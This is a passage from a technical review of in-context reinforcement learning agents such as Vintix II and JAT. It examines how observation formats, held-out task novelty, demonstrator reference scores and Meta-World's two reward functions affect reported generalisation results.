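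Researchers could fix this by relabelling recorded Kinetix episodes. Colour doesn't affect how the shapes move, so they could swap the roles in an episode and recalculate its rewards, cutting it off where the new rules would have ended it. For Vintix II, they would also need new demonstrators to supply the right action for each state under the new roles. Polubarov and colleagues already trained general Kinetix agents before fine-tuning them on individual levels, and could fine-tune them on the swapped versions too. If the training data then contained several role assignments for each layout, an agent could no longer choose the right action just by recognising the layout.

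## What do shared observation and action spaces make possible, and what do they reveal?

An agent can also recognise a task by how many numbers an observation contains, which is a much cruder clue than a Kinetix layout. A Meta-World observation has 39 and a HalfCheetah observation has 17, so a model that handles both can tell them apart before it receives any reward. Using the same format for every task removes this clue.

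### Why most methods assume one format

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. Its first layer computes Wx + b, where x is the observation and W is a weight matrix with one column for each number in x. If W has 39 columns, it cannot multiply an observation of 17 numbers. The last layer restricts the size of the action output in the same way. Meta-learning methods such as MAML and RL² carry one set of weights from task to task, so the tasks normally need observations and actions of the same size.

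Each number in the observation also has to mean the same thing in every task. If the weights for the fifth number have adapted to the height of an object, and the fifth number in a new task is the speed of a joint, the network will run without an error but produce nonsense.

Many formal definitions include this assumption. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) defines a family of tasks as

M(c) = (S, A, T_c, r_c),

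where c is a hidden variable that selects the task. The transition rule T and the reward r depend on c, while the states S and actions A do not. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) points out that S and A could depend on c as well, then restricts itself to the case where they don't.

Shared spaces also make it possible to describe how two tasks differ. For example, the overlap condition of Dorfman and colleagues compares the results of taking the same action in the same state under two tasks. This comparison is impossible if an action consists of 4 numbers in one task and 17 in the other, although the agent hardly needs it to tell which task it faces.

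### A separate encoder and decoder for each group

Vintix and Vintix II handle many formats by dividing the tasks into groups. Each group has its own encoder, a small network that turns an observation, action and reward into a vector of standard length (1,024 numbers in Vintix and 1,536 in Vintix II). One transformer, shared by all groups, processes these vectors. The group's own decoder then turns the transformer's output into the right number of action values. In Vintix II, the decoder starts from a random vector with as many values as the action and moves it towards an action in 32 small steps.

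The shared transformer could in principle carry skills from one domain to another, but neither Vintix paper tests this by comparing the full model with one trained on a single domain. Gallouédec and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no work demonstrating such transfer in generalist agents.

The model has to use the correct encoder and decoder, so it receives the identity of the group. Polubarov and colleagues stress that it never receives the identity of the task. How much this withholds depends on the size of the group. If n tasks are equally likely, identifying one takes log₂ n bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. Once the group is known, the average number of bits still missing is

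(1/n) Σ g log₂ g,

where the sum runs over the groups and g is the number of tasks in each. Sorting the training tasks by the dimensions in the two papers' dataset tables gives these results:

| Suite | Training tasks | Formats | Bits needed to identify a task | Bits still missing once the format is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 45 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Industrial-Benchmark | 16 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
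| Kinetix, as stored for Vintix II | 42 | 3 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Bi-DexHands | 15 | 7 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| MuJoCo | 11 | 9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

The agent cannot tell from the group which of the 45 Meta-World tasks it faces, but in MuJoCo the group either identifies the task or narrows it to two. HalfCheetah and Walker2d both have 17 observation values and 6 action values, and Humanoid and HumanoidStandup also share a format. Each of the other seven tasks has its own format, so the encoder works as a task label. This is one reason Vintix II can do so well on MuJoCo in its first episode. It also means that improvement in later episodes on those seven tasks cannot come from working out which training task it is.

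The last column counts only what the format leaves undetermined about the task, which the first observation may reveal. On the Industrial-Benchmark, for instance, the setpoint is one of the six observed numbers. A shared format also doesn't always make a suite hard. All 20 CityLearn training tasks share a format, and Vintix II matches the demonstrator on every one from a cold start. Hiding the task's identity makes a suite harder only if the tasks require different behaviour and the observations don't show which behaviour is right.

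The groups may also be smaller than these counts suggest. Polubarov and colleagues say that tasks in a group share the dimensions of their observations and actions and also the meaning of each number in them. HalfCheetah and Walker2d have different bodies, so applying this strictly would separate them and leave only the two humanoid tasks together. The average missing information in MuJoCo would then fall from 0.4 bits to 0.2.

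Software settings can also change the format of a task. Each Ant observation has 105 numbers in the Vintix dataset and 27 in the Vintix II dataset. An encoder built for one could not process the other, even though the robot and the goal are the same.

### The seven formats of Bi-DexHands

Bi-DexHands lies between Meta-World and MuJoCo in how much the observation and action format reveals about the task, so it can help check whether tasks with more revealing formats score higher. The table gives Vintix II's normalised scores on the 15 Bi-DexHands training tasks.

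| Observation numbers | Action numbers | Training tasks | Cold start | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 52 | Closing a door inward, lifting a pot, opening a pen, using scissors, swinging a cup, pressing a switch | 1.0 on all six | 1.0 on all six |
| 422 | 52 | Catch Abreast, Catch Over2Underarm, Catch Underarm | 0.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 428 | 52 | Stacking blocks, pushing a block | 1.0, 0.5 | 1.0, 1.0 |
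| 420 | 52 | Opening a bottle cap | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 425 | 52 | Grasping and placing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 446 | 52 | Throwing and catching two objects | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 422 | 40 | Reorienting an object | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The shared format leaves the most uncertainty about which task the model faces in the group of six, yet Vintix II matches the demonstrator on all six tasks from a cold start. The model can probably tell them apart by the positions and movements of the objects, such as a door, a cup or a pair of scissors.

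The four tasks that have their own format help to separate two kinds of failure. The model's score of 0.4 on reorienting an object cannot come from confusing the task with another training task, because no other task uses that encoder. The model may still have inferred the wrong target or been unable to control the fingers well enough. The demonstrator was itself erratic on this task, with a return that varied by about 2,000 around an average of 3,040 in the first Vintix paper.

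The model's difficulty with pushing a block looks more like a failure to identify the task, which shares a format with stacking blocks. Demonstrations in the prompt raise its score from 0.5 to 1.0, so it can evidently make the right movements once it is shown them. The prompt might also supply other information, such as where the block should go, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model had confused the two tasks.

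### The task that could not run

In four of the five held-out tasks in Bi-DexHands' ML20 test, observations have 417 numbers and actions have 52, so these tasks can use the encoder and decoder of the group of six. In the fifth, Hand Over, observations have 398 numbers and actions have 40. No training task has this format, so neither Vintix model has an encoder that can read Hand Over's observations or a decoder trained to produce its actions.

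Polubarov and colleagues entered a score of 0 for Hand Over, the level of a random policy, and call this choice conservative in the Vintix II paper. It is conservative only if the other four scores average more than 0. Vintix II's other four cold-start scores average about −0.48, so the zero raises the mean to −0.38. It also raises the interquartile mean, which the paper uses for its domain scores, from −0.45 to about −0.27.

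The first Vintix paper also reports Hand Over inconsistently, with a score of 0 in the text but 0.95 ± 0.03 in the results table. The row above, for lifting a pot, has exactly the same figures, so the table entry for Hand Over is probably a copying error. An average recalculated from the table would be far too high.

A score of 0 also equates a model that cannot act with one that acts at random. It would be clearer to report the average score on the four tasks that ran and state that the fifth was incompatible.

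The incompatibility comes more from the architecture than from the task. Hand Over is much like Catch Underarm, except that the bases of the hands don't move, so it has 24 fewer observation values and 12 fewer action values. Researchers could probably run it through the catching group's encoder by filling the 24 missing observations with constants and ignoring 12 of the outputs. The model might still do badly, since it learned to catch with hands whose bases could move, but its score would then be meaningful.

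The same restriction influences which tasks researchers hold out. For Controlgym, Polubarov and colleagues gave priority to test tasks whose formats also occur in training. This was reasonable, but it means a held-out task can be new to Vintix II only in its dynamics, reward or appearance.

### Making tasks harder to recognise

Tasks with the same format can still have recognisably different values. The first Vintix paper tries to reduce these differences by multiplying each task's rewards by a fixed factor and normalising the observations.

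The reward factors matter less than they might seem to, because they differ only within MuJoCo, where the format already comes close to identifying the task. They are 1.0 for every task in Meta-World and Bi-DexHands, and for every Industrial-Benchmark task after a common division by 100. The two humanoid tasks are the clearest case in which the factors could hide a difference between tasks. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, the demonstrator earns about 7.5 per step on Humanoid and 301 on HumanoidStandup. Multiplying these by 0.1 and 0.01 respectively gives about 0.75 and 3.0, which reduces a 40-fold difference to a fourfold one. The starting positions still distinguish the two tasks, since one body starts upright and the other on the floor.

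In Meta-World, any disguise therefore has to come from the observations. The usual way to normalise a number x is

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ is its mean and σ is its standard deviation. The effect depends on which data supply μ and σ. Suppose a handle is always at a height of 0.10 in a drawer task and 0.20 in a door task. If both tasks contribute equally to one mean and standard deviation, the heights become −1 and +1, which are just as easy to tell apart as before. If each task has its own mean, both heights become 0 and the clue is gone.

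Polubarov and colleagues don't say which of these methods they used. Separate statistics for each task would make the model rely more on its context. In the Industrial-Benchmark, a setpoint that stays constant within a task would always equal its mean, so normalising would erase it, and the agent would have to infer a value that the original benchmark includes in the observation.

Separate statistics would also complicate tests on new tasks, because each new task needs a mean before the agent starts. That mean has to come from earlier data on the task or from a substitute such as the training average. Using earlier data would give the agent some information about the task in advance, so the test would not be a completely cold start.

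The reported gain in performance could have come from putting the inputs on similar scales, which generally helps neural networks train, even if the tasks remained easy to recognise. Comparing normalisation statistics shared across tasks with separate statistics for each task would help to isolate the effect of hiding the task. Both put the inputs on similar scales, but only separate statistics remove differences between the tasks' averages. Researchers could also train a simple classifier to name the task from a single normalised observation. If the classifier were nearly always right, Vintix could also recognise the task from one observation.

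### Putting every task into one format

JAT avoids separate encoders by making all vector observations the same length. Gallouédec and colleagues append the reward to the observation and add zeros until the total reaches 377 numbers, just enough for the longest observation in their data. One linear layer then processes all of these observations, as well as continuous actions.

A Meta-World observation and its reward fill 40 of the 377 places, and the other 337 contain zeros. The model receives no group label, but it can easily infer the format from where the zeros begin. Padding also forces unrelated quantities to share weights. For example, the fifth place might hold an object's position in one suite and a joint angle in another. Every Bi-DexHands observation is too long to fit in the 377 places.

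JAT reached 84.8% of the demonstrators' level on MuJoCo and 65.5% on Meta-World, both on tasks from its training data. Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that some of the Meta-World failures occurred because the tasks share identical observation and action formats, which left it unclear which task was required. They give the basketball task as an example of one that the model did not learn at all. The difference between the suites fits this explanation, but Meta-World might just have been harder for JAT to imitate. In a separate analysis, they found that JAT could identify the requested task without a prompt even in the worst case they studied.

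Vintix scored 1.02 on basketball from a cold start, in the same format and without a task label, so a shared format does not make the task impossible to identify. Vintix had access to 8,192 steps of history, while JAT's attention covered 256 steps (512 tokens at two tokens per step). Vintix also trained on histories that included poor behaviour, so more than one difference could explain its success.

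Another solution is to turn every number into a separate token, as the earlier generalist agent Gato did. The sequence can then hold observations of any length, but it fills up quickly, which would be a serious drawback for a model that learns from its own history. A Meta-World step has 39 observation numbers and 4 action numbers, so a context of 4,096 tokens would hold about 95 steps, less than one of Vintix II's 100-step episodes. For a Bi-DexHands task with 417 observation numbers and 52 action numbers, it would hold only eight complete steps. Vintix II fits 4,096 steps into the same number of tokens.

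### Lists of parts in Kinetix

Kinetix's standard observation is a list of parts, so a network can apply the same weights to every wheel. This makes it much easier for the network to reuse what it has learned when a level has an extra wheel or lists the same wheels in a different order.

Polubarov and colleagues used this format to train the demonstrators for Vintix II, with a separate general agent for each of the three level sizes. In the recorded data, however, each observation is a fixed vector of 140, 247 or 679 numbers, depending on the level size, while every action has six numbers. Vintix II therefore has three Kinetix groups, with 8, 18 and 16 training levels.

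A fixed vector depends on the order in which parts are listed, so swapping two identical wheels changes the vector but not the scene. This order gives a model one more clue for recognising levels it has memorised. It also makes generalising harder, because the model has to learn separately that a wheel in the first position behaves like a wheel in the third. Padding small levels to the large format would have put all 42 levels in one group, though the number of empty positions would still have shown roughly how many parts a level had.

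Kinetix can use lists of parts because the same set of properties describes everything in it. A fingertip force and a room's temperature share no such set of properties, so the method does not extend easily to all ten of Vintix II's domains.

### Models for changing sets of actions

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2023) modifies Algorithm Distillation, which cannot accept a new action because its final layer has one output for each action. The modified model, Headless-AD, removes that layer. It represents each available action by a random vector, outputs a vector and chooses an action whose vector is similar to that output. Because the random vectors carry no fixed meaning, the model has to learn from its context what each action does.

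Headless-AD was tested in a version of Dark Room with five different sets of actions and separate goals for training and testing. Some of the test sets were new and larger than those in training. Headless-AD adapted to the change in size without losing performance, which the original architecture could not do. This shows generalisation to a new action space, but in a small grid world with discrete actions. Controlling the two robot hands in Bi-DexHands requires 40 or 52 continuous values at once, and the agent would also have to handle varying observations.

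More recently, *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presented YamRL, which does not fix the form of an action in advance. A recurrent network generates a sequence of bytes, a shared decoder converts it into values, and the environment determines whether it can execute them. The agent learns which values to produce through trial and error. The same configuration learned three tasks, which required an integer, a pair of control values and a decimal force respectively. This shows that one mechanism can learn several kinds of action, but not that a trained agent can transfer a skill from one kind to another, which Vintix II would need to do to attempt Hand Over.

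Polubarov and colleagues say that current models cannot transfer to entirely new domains because they depend on input and output dimensions, and they describe removing this dependence as an open challenge. A direct test would train one model on several observation and action formats and evaluate it on another, with no new encoder or decoder and no further training. It should also include a familiar task in the new format, such as a known robot with its sensors reordered. Only the format would be new in that task, so it would be the cause of any failure.

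## How different are the held-out tasks from the training tasks?

A held-out task in a familiar format may be a training task with slightly stronger gravity, or it may need a movement that no training task contains. Vintix II's tests cover this range. Polubarov and colleagues held out 46 tasks and altered the physics of the 11 MuJoCo training tasks, for 57 test tasks in all.

There is no standard measure of how different two tasks are, but the five main suites can be ranked fairly clearly by how much their held-out tasks differ from their training tasks. In MuJoCo and the Industrial-Benchmark, only a numerical value changes. In Kinetix the whole layout changes, and in Meta-World and Bi-DexHands the agent faces a different kind of task. The averages below are unweighted means of the published cold-start scores.

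| Suite | Training tasks | What is new in the test | Vintix II's scores on the new tasks | Average on training tasks | Average on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 11 | Gravity 10% higher or lower; viscosity of 0.05 or 0.1 instead of 0 | 1.0 on ten, 0.8 on one | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Industrial-Benchmark | 16 setpoints, from 0 to 75 | Setpoints 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 | 1.0 on all five | 0.97 | 1.00 |
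| Kinetix | 42 handmade levels | Six other handmade levels | 1.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Meta-World (ML45) | 45 families | Five other families | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Bi-DexHands (ML20) | 15 | Five other tasks, one of which the model could not run | 0.3, 0.1, −1.0, −1.3 | 0.82 | −0.48 |

On new tasks, the model loses almost none of its score in the first two suites and most of it in the other three. The first Vintix model shows the same pattern where the two papers overlap. It scored 0.96 to 0.98 on the new setpoints and came close to the demonstrator on the altered MuJoCo tasks, but it scored between −0.04 and 0.35 on the ML45 tasks and between −1.27 and 0.29 on the four ML20 tasks it could run. Polubarov and colleagues concluded that the model could not yet handle significantly new tasks.

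Unless the small changes require adaptation, we can't conclude that these models adapt to them but not to large ones.

### Altered physics in MuJoCo

In InvertedPendulum, the agent earns one point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 1,000. The demonstrator earns all 1,000 under standard physics but only 222 on average under altered physics. Neither a 10% change in gravity nor a little drag should make the pole impossible to balance, so a demonstrator trained for the new conditions should score close to 1,000.

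The most likely explanation is that the researchers reused the old demonstrators. Polubarov and colleagues trained their MuJoCo demonstrators to imitate the recordings in the JAT dataset, and they don't mention training new ones for the altered physics. This is an inference, since neither Vintix paper states outright that the demonstrators stayed the same.

If it is correct, the normalised score compares the model with a policy that ignores the change, so a model that copied the standard demonstrator perfectly, without adapting to the altered physics, would score about 1. The fourth column below gives the score of an agent that adapted well enough to earn the same return under the altered physics as the demonstrator earns under standard physics.

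| Task | Demonstrator, standard physics | Demonstrator, altered physics | Score for earning the standard return | Vintix II, cold start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 222 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 2,264 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Ant | 6,421 | 4,990 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,786 | 7,332 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Walker2d | 5,357 | 5,169 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The running robots may be unable to reach the standard return because a thicker medium slows them down, but this limit does not apply to the pendulum. Vintix II's score of 0.8 means that the pole stayed up for about 179 steps, so the model fails much as the unadapted demonstrator does. Its score would be 0.17 if it were measured against a demonstrator that balances the pole for 1,000 steps.

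The demonstrator's return changes by less than 4% on the six tasks missing from the table. Those tasks give an agent almost nothing to adapt to, so a score of 1.0 on them isn't evidence of adaptation either.

Vintix II is unlikely to have learned to compensate for altered physics, because each robot in its training data moves under a single setting of gravity and viscosity. The data contain no examples of a demonstrator adapting to a body that responds differently from usual.

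The first Vintix model's slower improvement under altered physics may only reflect the way noise fades over each of its training histories, though it looks like adaptation. If altered physics lowers the rewards, the model may act as if it were still at an early, noisy stage of a history, and so take longer to reach full-strength actions.

Researchers could settle the question by training a new demonstrator for each altered version of the task and reporting the old demonstrator's score as a baseline. The most useful changes would make the old demonstrator fail but leave the task solvable for a new one.

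### New setpoints in the Industrial-Benchmark

The reference scores are more reliable in the Industrial-Benchmark, because Polubarov and colleagues appear to have trained demonstrators at the test setpoints too. But a new setpoint may not require new behaviour. If the agent can see the setpoint p, as in the original benchmark, one policy could in principle handle all 21 values.

The new values are also only modestly beyond the old ones. With the other settings unchanged, raising p from 0 to 75 multiplies the operational cost by about 4.5, and raising it from 75 to 100 multiplies it by another 1.6. The demonstrators' returns change smoothly across the boundary, from −471 at a setpoint of 70 to −474 at 75, −485 at 80 and −508 at 85. An agent that has learned how the best settings shift with p only has to extrapolate that trend.

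Both Vintix models do at least as well on the new setpoints as on the old ones. The first model averages 0.97 on the new setpoints and 0.96 on the old, although Polubarov and colleagues describe its final performance on new setpoints as slightly lower. When unseen tasks are no harder than familiar ones, they are probably not very new to the model.

The result would be more impressive if separate normalisation for each setpoint had hidden p from the model. Even then, a policy tuned for p = 75 might do well at 80 or 85 without inferring anything. Running the demonstrator for 75 on the five test setpoints would show how much a model could gain by adapting.

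### Near relatives in the other suites

More than half of the 46 held-out tasks differ from the training tasks in this milder way. Five have new setpoints, 11 have new weather conditions in Sinergym, four have new months in CityLearn and four have new roads in MetaDrive. Most of the 46 tasks are therefore less novel than the word "unseen" suggests.

The Sinergym tasks use the same two types of building in training and testing. Vintix II trained on hot and cool weather, and the test uses mixed weather, which presumably lies somewhere between the two. In MetaDrive, the task names suggest that two of the four test roads also appear in training, one with traffic cones added and the other with them removed. The demonstrators' returns are consistent with this, since they are close within each pair (611 and 616 for one, 535 and 552 for the other). Good driving on these two roads is weak evidence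 of how the model would drive on an unfamiliar one.

In HumEnv, one test task has the same name as a training task in which the body has to rotate around an axis. Their reference scores differ slightly, so one name may be missing a minus sign, which would make the test task a rotation in the opposite direction. Vintix II scores 0.5 on the training task and 0.1 on the test task.

Looking at the nearest training tasks can also prevent a wrong explanation for a failure. Vintix II scores −0.1 from a cold start on controlling one building in a September with mixed weather, a held-out task. It scores only 0.1 and 0.0 for the same building in the hot and cool Septembers it trained on, so the low held-out score does not by itself show a failure to generalise.

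CityLearn shows a moderate drop more clearly. The model scores 1.0 on all 20 training months and 0.8 on all four new ones. Each month's demonstrator follows a schedule that an optimiser computed for that month, so some of the perfect training scores could come from memorised schedules.

### Six new levels in Kinetix

Kinetix's original split used random levels for training and handmade ones for testing. Polubarov and colleagues could not use this split for Vintix II because they had reliable demonstrators only for handmade levels. They trained on 42 of these and held out six, chosen for their difficulty. Most of Vintix II's training levels therefore came from the original test set.

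The names of the levels give a rough idea of how close each held-out level is to the training set:

| Held-out level | Vintix II, cold start | Related training levels, with cold-start scores |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, hard version | 1.0 | Three other arm levels, all 1.0 |
| Balancing a unicycle | 0.4 | Three other unicycle levels, all 1.0 |
| Lunar lander, hard version | 0.3 | A lander with a chain, 1.0 |
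| Walker | 0.2 | An easier walker, −0.2 |
| Pinball, hard version | 0.1 | None with a similar name |
| Thrust block | 0.0 | Many thruster levels, nearly all 1.0 |

The only held-out level that the model solves closely resembles three training levels. The unicycle and thruster levels also have close matches in training, but the model doesn't solve them. The model already fails on the easier version of the walker level, so its low score on the harder one may not be due to novelty.

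Context should be useful in these levels, unlike in the tasks with altered physics or new setpoints, because the model's observations omit the colours and its training didn't establish which shapes should touch. But the levels also require new movements, so a low score could mean that the model misidentified the task or that it couldn't control the machine.

The original Kinetix agents faced only the second of these problems, because they could see the colours. To measure how far the agents' control skills generalise, Matthews and colleagues built levels with a movable body in the centre and a target at the top that it could not reach, so the best an agent could do was move the body directly underneath the target. They tried a car, a snake, a body with a thruster and 2,000 randomly generated bodies, and checked whether the body's horizontal position followed the target's.

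A random agent showed no relationship between the two positions. The trained agent followed the target very well with the car and the thruster, somewhat less well with the snake, and only loosely with the random bodies. It had evidently learned a general skill of moving towards a goal, but the skill weakened as the bodies became less conventional. This experiment isolates the effect of distance from the training tasks better than the six held-out levels, because the task stays the same and only the body changes.

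Matthews and colleagues also trained the general agent further on individual large levels and compared it with agents that learned each level from scratch. The general agent had previously trained only on medium levels, for 5 billion steps. Across the large levels, it usually learned faster, and it learned to complete the hard versions of the hopper and the walker, which agents starting from scratch could not do consistently. On one level with a thruster and large obstacles, its earlier training made it learn more slowly.

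The general agent could not solve the hard hopper or walker before it practised on them, but its earlier training had made them learnable. A test without practice would have missed this benefit. Similarly, a general agent's success rate of about 5% on the level with the jumping car was enough for it to learn that level reliably with a little more training. Because this practice changes the weights, these results do not show that a model with fixed weights could make the same progress through its context.

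### Doors and a kettle in Bi-DexHands

Three of the four ML20 test tasks that Vintix II could run involve doors, but only one of its 15 training tasks does, and in that task the hands close a door inward. Vintix II gets its lowest score in the domain on the most similar test task, closing a door outward. It scores about 345, while a random policy scores 930 and the demonstrator scores 1,380. The model may be repeating the inward movement on a door that has to move the other way, but the score alone is not enough to confirm this.

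The two Vintix models fail in almost exactly the same way:

| Test task | Vintix | Vintix II |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a door inward | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| Opening a door outward | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| Pouring from a kettle | −0.99 | −1.0 |
| Closing a door outward | −1.27 | −1.3 |

These scores vary by no more than 0.03. Agents that were exploring would probably get more varied results, especially since the two models have different training methods and the second is about three times as large. It seems more likely that both models apply much the same fixed behaviour to each task. Polubarov and colleagues report that, on the task of opening a door inward, the first model stayed at about 31% of the demonstrator's level throughout. Its score of roughly 0.3 should therefore not count as evidence that it partly learned the task during the test.

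### Is ML45 a reasonable test?

Polubarov and colleagues cite two papers for the view that ML45 is unrealistic without extra information, but only one of them makes that claim.

In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) distinguish between tasks and variants of a task. A new goal position is a variant, while picking up a block instead of opening a door is a new task. They argue that an agent needs to learn how to adapt only when its training tasks are very diverse. With 45 tasks, it can usually tell which one it faces from a single look at the objects on the table, then use the skill it has already learned for that task. Adding more tasks should eventually make adaptation necessary, but long before then the agent struggles to learn so many different tasks at once. They conclude that learning to adapt to new tasks from just 45 is "not realistic without additional assumptions".

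Experiments by Grigsby and colleagues support the part about learning many tasks at once. With an ordinary loss function, a task with large returns can dominate training. They replaced the usual losses with classification losses, which depend much less on the size of the returns. After 100 million steps, their agent's success rate on the 45 training families was more than twice that of the original RL² agent after the same number of steps. This shows that training was a serious bottleneck, but not how many families an agent would need to train on to handle five new ones.

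In another experiment, more relevant to that question, they randomly divided 68 types of task in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, into training and test sets. The agent had two attempts at each new layout. Even after training on dozens of task types, it did better on the second attempt in only a small set of tasks.

The other paper that Polubarov and colleagues cite is by Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They tested MuZero, an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, and compared it with a similar agent that used Q-learning and did not plan. Both trained on Meta-World for 50 million steps, using camera images. The researchers then measured success on the test families twice, first without practice and then after 10 million steps of further training on them:

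| Test | Agent | Training families | Test families, no practice | Test families, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| ML10 | Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| ML45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| ML45 | Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |

On ML1, where only the goal is new, both agents generalised perfectly or almost perfectly. That test was also easier because they received object positions instead of images, but the gap between these results and 17.7% is still large.

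The high scores after practice do not show that the agents adapted quickly, because they practiced for ten million steps, more than 2,400 times what fits in Vintix II's context, and their weights changed along the way. Agents with earlier training did learn the new families faster than agents that started from scratch. Anand and colleagues call this "weak positive transfer", a much milder conclusion than calling the test unrealistic.

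They offer several explanations for the weakness. MuZero learned its world model from the training families, so the model might be inaccurate on other tasks, and its internal features might suit only the rewards seen in training. MuZero also had to discover the new reward function by exploring, which they think may be the main obstacle. Its memory covered just 15 frames, so little can be concluded from the result about what an agent with thousands of steps of context could do.

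Other results suggest that ML45 is possible. MAML and RL² had some success on its five test families, as did Vintix II when given demonstrations. JAT, whose training data included all 50 families, scores between 0.47 and 0.95 on these five, so a transformer can learn the movements if it trains on them.

Transfer from related skills seems to be missing. The first Vintix model scores 0.98 on picking up an object and placing it, and 1.04 on doing so with a wall in the way, but only 0.01 on picking an object out of a bin. Grigsby and colleagues are probably right that 45 families are too few for reliable adaptation, but this prediction is about the size of the training set and doesn't imply that the five held-out tasks themselves rule out adaptation.

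When an agent does well on ML1 and poorly on ML45, we can't tell from the two scores how different a new task can be from the training tasks before the agent fails. Researchers could build an intermediate test from Meta-World's existing task families. In four of these, the arm presses a button either from the front or from above, with or without a wall in the way. An agent could train on three of the four, along with unrelated families, and be tested on the fourth. It would have practised both parts of the new task but never the combination. ML45 currently uses all four families for training.

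### How many training tasks are enough?

Anand and colleagues describe the difficulty of generalisation in terms of the number of training tasks and the breadth of the distribution they come from. This helps explain why 16 tasks seem to be plenty in the Industrial-Benchmark and 45 seem to be few in Meta-World. The Industrial-Benchmark's setpoints lie along a single line, and 16 of them cover most of it at intervals of five. If the tasks varied independently in two ways, the same spacing would require 16², or 256, tasks, and if they varied in three ways, it would require 4,096. Manipulation tasks differ in many more ways, including the objects, grip, direction of movement and order of steps. Real tasks share structure, so an agent may not need to cover every combination, but 45 examples are still very sparse.

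The most direct evidence comes from Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels. Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 500 or an unlimited number of levels per game and tested them on new levels. Agents trained on more levels did better on the new ones.

The number of training levels also changed how useful a method looked. The researchers gave MuZero an additional objective of predicting its own future observations or internal states. This barely helped with ten training levels but helped a lot with 100 or more. With 500, it raised the score on new levels from 0.50 to as much as 0.64, out of a maximum of 1. On ML45, a version of the same objective raised success on the test families only from 17.7% to 18.5%. The method may not suit new tasks, or 45 families may be too few for it to help.

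MuZero's success on new families is lower after training on 45 families (ML45) than after training on ten (ML10), while the Q-learning agent's is higher. These results can't show whether additional families help, because the two tests hold out different families and give each training family a different amount of practice. The total training budget was the same in both, so each ML45 family received about 1.1 million steps and each ML10 family received 5 million.

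The two Vintix models raise a similar problem. The second was trained on 209 tasks, up from 87, but the added tasks came from new domains. Meta-World still had 45 training tasks and Bi-DexHands 15, and average cold-start scores on their unseen tasks hardly changed. This suggests that adding driving or heating tasks does little to improve performance on unseen robot-hand tasks, although the training method also changed. In the first paper, Polubarov and colleagues noted that even studies of in-context learning in toy environments used far more tasks than they did.

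Programs can generate more tasks, but many of those tasks may be useless. Matthews and colleagues suspect that this is one reason progress is slow on large Kinetix levels, since a random level with more parts is more likely to be unsolvable. Like Kinetix, XLand, a suite of generated three-dimensional worlds, uses generated tasks for training and handmade ones for testing. Its code is not public, but XLand-MiniGrid, an open grid-world version, has millions of distinct tasks. Grigsby and colleagues call XLand-MiniGrid a promising place to study adaptation over more than two episodes.

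Meta-World could also give a clearer answer than it has so far if researchers trained the same model on 5, 15 and 45 task families and always tested it on the same five. They would need to run the experiment once with the total amount of data fixed and once with the amount per family fixed, because adding families reduces the data for each family in the first case and increases the total in the second.

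## How do reward versions, reference scores and averages change a ranking?

Changing how behaviour is scored can reverse the ranking of two agents, even when they train and are tested on exactly the same tasks. This happened by accident in Meta-World, because the reward functions changed and many papers kept comparing new results with old ones.

### Meta-World's two reward functions

Yu and colleagues based all the original reward functions, now called V1, on one they wrote for picking up and placing an object. It rewards a fixed sequence of steps: move the gripper above the object, lower it, close it, lift the object, carry it to the goal and put it down. For other tasks they removed the steps that did not apply, so the reward for reaching kept only the step of moving towards a target. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and climbs to about 1,200 per step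 on success. McLean and colleagues report that on some tasks an agent could optimise the V1 reward without ever reaching a high success rate.

The replacement, V2, has a mostly separate function for each of the 50 tasks and pays at most 10 per step. Each function combines several conditions, such as "the gripper is near the handle". A condition has a value between 0 and 1, and reaches 1 when it is satisfied. To require two conditions with values a and b at once, V2 uses the Hamacher product,

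ab / (a + b − ab).

If both conditions are at 0.5, the product is 0.33. If a is 1, the product is b, so a satisfied condition no longer affects the reward. The designers wanted PPO to learn each task within 20 million steps, and PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

V2 overwrote V1 in the software without clear versioning. The original Meta-World paper reports V1 results in its conference version and V2 results in the later revision. McLean and colleagues now offer both reward functions as explicit options, so researchers can reproduce either set of results.

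The difference in scale matters most when one network has to learn many tasks. Soft actor-critic and similar methods train a Q-function, which predicts how much reward will follow an action. Suppose the correct predictions are 1,000 on one task and 10 on another, and the network is wrong by 10% on both. The squared errors are 10,000 and 1, so training concentrates almost entirely on the first task. When McLean and colleagues trained a multi-task version of soft actor-critic on both reward functions, its Q-function had a much lower error under V2 and the agent succeeded more often. (The error would be lower on smaller numbers anyway, so the higher success rate is the better evidence.)

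### How the change reordered the multi-task methods

McLean and colleagues ran their main experiments on MT10 and MT50, Meta-World's multi-task tests, in which an agent trains and is tested on the same 10 or 50 task families. The agent sees the goal and a task label, so these experiments don't measure adaptation, but they clearly show how changing the reward can affect results. McLean and colleagues reimplemented several methods with the settings from the original papers, trained each with ten random seeds, and tested it once at each of 50 goal locations per task.

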